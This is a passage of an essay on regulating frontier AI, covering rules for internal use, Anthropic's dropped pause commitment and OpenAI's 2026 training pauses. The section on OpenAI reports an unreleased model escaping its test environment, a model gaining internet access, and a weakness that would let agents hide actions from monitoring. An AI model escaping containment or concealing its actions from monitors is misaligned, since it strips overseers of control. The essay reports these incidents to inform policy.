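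A rule that takes effect when a company sells a model would come too late if the company has been using it internally for months. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues found that rules for internal use appeared to be absent, and warned that the chance to introduce them might soon pass. A company that uses AI to speed up its research may pull further ahead of its rivals, which would give it less reason to release its best models at all. Stix and colleagues recommend checking a system for hidden goals before staff may use it, and agreeing emergency plans with governments in advance. They considered dangerous germs, new chemicals and new pesticides the closest precedents from other industries, because harm from these can spread fast and be hard to reverse.

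By late 2026 some developers were asking for similar rules themselves. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) describes Amodei's plan to require companies to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and to let regulators block either step. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. The wait would give people time to review a process that might otherwise move too fast for them.

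AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears in a country. The group previously imagined that an international agreement would come first, but now thinks it may be good to start with national rules.

### Which commitments held in 2026?

Until laws of this kind exist, early control depends largely on what companies promise. Anthropic made one of the best-known promises in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out safety measures for each level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's measures in place before reaching that level.

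Anthropic dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. It blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4.

Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now regard any developer's safety commitments as worthless. Others disputed how firm the promise had been. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum post, recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy might change as they learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting similar policies.

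Anthropic received the Pentagon's ultimatum on the day it dropped the pledge, but it kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It may have treated the two commitments differently because keeping the limits meant losing a customer, whereas a pause could have meant losing its place among the leading developers. The limits were also narrower, so everyone would have noticed if it had given them up. This is a guess based on two commitments from one company.

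OpenAI paused training twice, each time after a safety incident. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. In September, it again paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the September incident, with internet access barred.

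OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

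Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, this time without an incident prompting it. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and Nolan reports that it may wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. It is also moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei called the delays costly.

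Investors didn't seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, but one morning's trading can't show what they would think of a year's delay. Anthropic is also trying out the waiting period Amodei proposed, but for 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period he suggested for everyone. He still argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a complete halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

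Companies find it easier to keep promises that don't slow them down. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met one of its goals on 6 October, almost three months early. It had promised to automate the search for gaps in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and to find them at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The work is useful, but Anthropic chose the goal, set the date and judged the result.

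Companies did pause in 2026, and the pauses were probably expensive. But each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and the one promise that would have removed that choice in advance was gone by the end of February. Voluntary policies can still lead to laws, which companies can't rewrite on their own. GovAI says such policies served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

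### The case against early rules

The most obvious objection to early rules is that they are often wrong. Parson notes that researchers easily got around attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell research, because legislators had drawn the boundaries badly and science had moved on. A law requiring an officer to approve every movement of a patrol robot might look sensible today but be pointless in five years, if the dangerous decisions by then are about which databases the robot searches.

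Early rules can also protect companies that are already large. Anthropic can afford to assign 100 people to safety, but a firm with 20 employees can't. Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether revenue thresholds spare them the burden of the rules. In the model, if the approval step also kept out a cheaper competitor, costing the city another 3 million euros, early action would cost 21 million euros instead of 18 million, and waiting would be the better choice.

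Too much caution can also do harm. Parson suggests that some controls on nuclear power may cost too much or not work. He cites an estimate that pollution from American coal power stations killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone, compared with about 4,000 deaths that experts expect in total among people exposed to lower levels of radiation from the Chernobyl disaster. If strict rules on reactors kept coal plants running, those rules may have led to deaths. Slow approval of a medical AI could do the same.

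Supporters of adaptive regulation accept much of this and conclude that early rules should be easy to change. Parson wants regulators to be able to tighten, loosen or redirect controls as they learn more. As well as controlling AI, Bernardi and colleagues want society to prepare for its misuse, for example by training staff to recognise fraudulent messages and keeping spare capacity in power and water systems. These measures still help if someone builds a dangerous model in secret.

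Parson acknowledges that rules that can change quickly need experts who can change them, so some decisions would move from elected legislators to officials. People who already doubt that their government will regulate AI well may not welcome giving its agencies more freedom. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* shows the same tension. It asks for a government power to block dangerous models but also warns against overly broad powers.

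Rules that are easy to correct are also easy to weaken, so flexibility by itself doesn't favour safety. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI before most of them had applied, and Anthropic revised its scaling policy until it no longer included a promise to pause. Both had reasons for these changes. Bengio and colleagues propose one answer, automatic triggers that fix in advance what evidence will tighten or loosen a rule. Companies could still lobby over how regulators measure that evidence.

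Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge distrusted experts who work for the organisations behind a technology, because such experts tend to be too optimistic about it. An adaptive system would therefore need reviewers whose careers don't depend on what they conclude. For the patrol robot, the force could report every wrongful stop to an outside body, which would decide each year whether to keep the approval step.

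### Does public tolerance weaken early controls?

If people don't find a use of AI frightening, politicians may feel little pressure to regulate it until it has become hard to change. The history of nuclear power offers some support for this. Parson thinks that dread of an accident helped create broad agreement on strict safety, which engineers then built into reactors, training and routines. Car pollution caused less alarm at first, and governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up. But a reactor is also much easier to inspect than a million cars, so dread may not explain the difference.

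The evidence on AI doesn't fit the idea neatly. In the 2016 British survey, facial recognition for catching criminals was the most popular of the uses compared, yet the EU later placed some of its most detailed restrictions on live facial recognition by the police. Most people in 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons in 2020, but there is still no treaty against them. Average opinion may have mattered less than organised campaigners in the first case and powerful governments in the second.

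Tolerance could still plausibly have an effect where nobody is campaigning, though this is an inference rather than a finding. In a hypothetical case, a fire service buys robots to search burning buildings. People like the purpose, and some could die while a robot waits for approval, so the council orders robots that act alone. Three years later the police borrow them to patrol demonstrations. The public might now want an officer to approve each action, but the robots have no approval screen and the police have no staff trained to use one. The council could have cheaply included an approval mode in the original order, with a way for firefighters to switch it off.

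To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to record what people think of a use of AI before any rules exist, then track how strict the first rules are and how hard they are to change. Cities would be suitable for this research because many buy similar systems at different times. Researchers would also have to account for crime rates, budgets and the party in power, any of which could influence both public opinion and the rules.
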